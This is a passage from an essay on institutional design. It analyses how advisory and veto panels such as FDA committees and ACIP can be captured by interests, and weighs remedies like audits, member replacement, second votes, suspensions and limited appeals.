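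A register that closes on the day of the vote misses rewards that come later. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a count in which 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies. Many of these payments may have been ordinary consulting fees, and a count alone does not show which were rewards.

Disclosure forms also miss ties that run through another organisation. FDA committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up these representatives' roles in advocacy groups and the groups' donors. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the group's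 donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. The representatives often did not mention these roles at the meeting. The FDA's form covers such roles under "Other Involvements", a section that makes up about 2% of the form and does not mention advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

Publishing every briefing lets rivals and specialists look for errors that the members missed. This works best when the body also publishes earlier drafts, the names of those who wrote each part, and the experts it turned down, because readers can't tell from the final text what was removed. If the body publishes only after the vote, interest groups can't use the documents to plan how to pressure members, but a critic who finds a serious mistake will be too late to warn the members.

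Exit interviews can reveal influence that members did not recognise as improper. An interviewer might ask each member separately which fact mattered most to her and where she heard it. If nine members mention a cost figure that appears nowhere in the published briefing, somebody supplied it informally, and the interviewer can trace it. Interviews will miss members who knowingly took money, because they will lie, and members whose trainers shaped their whole outlook, because they will sincerely report that nobody influenced them.

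Someone independent of the body has to combine this evidence. An article in ProMarket argues for scoring agencies' decisions against an agreed index of capture, but acknowledges that neither the index nor enough qualified, unbiased auditors exist yet. An evaluator hired by the body will want to be hired again, so she should report to someone else.

The Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) is an example of an outside audit and its limits. The office works for Congress, not the FDA. It examined 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs, for which the FDA had issued 496 invitations to members. Conflicts kept members away 15 times. The FDA let one member with a financial conflict take part, and seven times it admitted members who might not appear impartial. The FDA publishes its reasons for the first kind of exception but not the second.

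GAO could count these decisions, but the public can't judge whether they were consistent, because the FDA does not publish how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. It withdrew its old guidance in 2019 and has not replaced it, though a law required it to issue guidance more than 13 years ago. A veto body should publish its rules on conflicts before it chooses its first member, so that an auditor can check its choices against them.

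### Replacing members

The mildest remedy is to replace a member whose independence is in doubt, but even this can change the body in unintended ways. A 2007 law limited how many experts with conflicts of interest the FDA could admit to its committees, until Congress removed the limit in 2012. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that the members' average expertise fell sharply after the law and that votes for approval became more common. Votes for approval would have been expected to become less common if experts with industry ties were the ones more likely to vote yes.

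Replacing everyone is far more dangerous, because whoever dismisses the members of a body as captured may get to choose the new ones. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which has advised on American vaccine policy since 1964. He called the old members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). PharmaVoice noted reports that some estimates of conflicts of interest across the health agencies had been exaggerated.

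Medical associations sued, accusing Kennedy of "packing" the committee with people who would give him the advice he wanted, according to Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks*. Each side was in effect accusing the other of capture. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked the new appointments and suspended the votes the new members had taken. He wrote that at most six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported in May that the government had appealed.

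Murphy relied on a law that requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and on the established procedure for choosing members, so he did not need proof that anyone had captured either committee. A court can check compliance with such rules much more easily than it can check Carpenter and Moss's three conditions. A designer can go further and separate the power to remove a member from the power to replace her, for example by filling every vacancy by lot from the alternates.

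### Second votes, suspensions and appeals

If an investigation finds that someone interfered with a panel, the obvious remedy is to put the question to a new one. But if merely alleging capture is enough to get a second vote, the losing side will allege it every time. In the airport example, a panel of 25 drawn from a public that slightly opposes the airport has a 42% chance of approving it. Without persuading or bribing anybody, the sponsor can raise its chance to 66% if it can demand one new panel after a defeat, and to 80% if it can demand two.

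The body could overturn the first refusal only if two new panels both approve. The sponsor's overall chance of approval then rises only from 42% to 52%. But this rule also blocks some sound proposals. If an opponent bought the original refusal of a proposal that 80% of honest panels would approve, the proposal has only a 64% chance of getting past both new panels.

Making the accuser pay for a failed challenge would discourage households but hardly deter a company that stands to gain $200 million. A better system would have an independent reviewer decide whether the evidence justifies a new vote, and let a public advocate bring the claim for people who could not afford to. The reviewer needn't require proof of intent. Just as a court presumes that private contact with a juror did harm, a veto body could order a new vote when someone had secretly rewritten the briefing, even if no one could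 prove who asked for it.

When a decision is irreversible, suspending the approval during an investigation is a small sacrifice to avoid a permanent mistake, but it also lets opponents win by delay. If the merging firms discount future gains at 10% a year, a year's suspension costs them about $18 million, and a competitor might pay for a stream of accusations to bring one about. A suspension should therefore end on a fixed date unless the investigator finds something. Penalties for knowingly false accusations would also help, as long as members who report honest suspicions have nothing to fear from them.

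If a decision can be appealed to a higher body, an interest can target that body instead. When three judges can overturn the decision of 25 citizens by majority vote, an interest needs to win over only two judges, and protecting the citizens does little good. The FDA's committees have this weakness, because the agency can set their votes aside. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that from 2010 to 2021 the agency followed its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, and it usually did not reconvene the committee before approving a drug that the members had voted against. It may have had good scientific reasons, but a company that loses the vote knows it can still win over the agency.

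The designer can make the appeal body less worth capturing by letting it send a case back but not decide it. An interest that captured the judges would then get one more panel, which raises the airport sponsor's chance from 42% to 66% instead of to certainty. Drawing the judges by lot after an appeal is lodged, and limiting them to questions of procedure, would make capturing them even less useful. The rules must also cap how many times the judges can send a case back.
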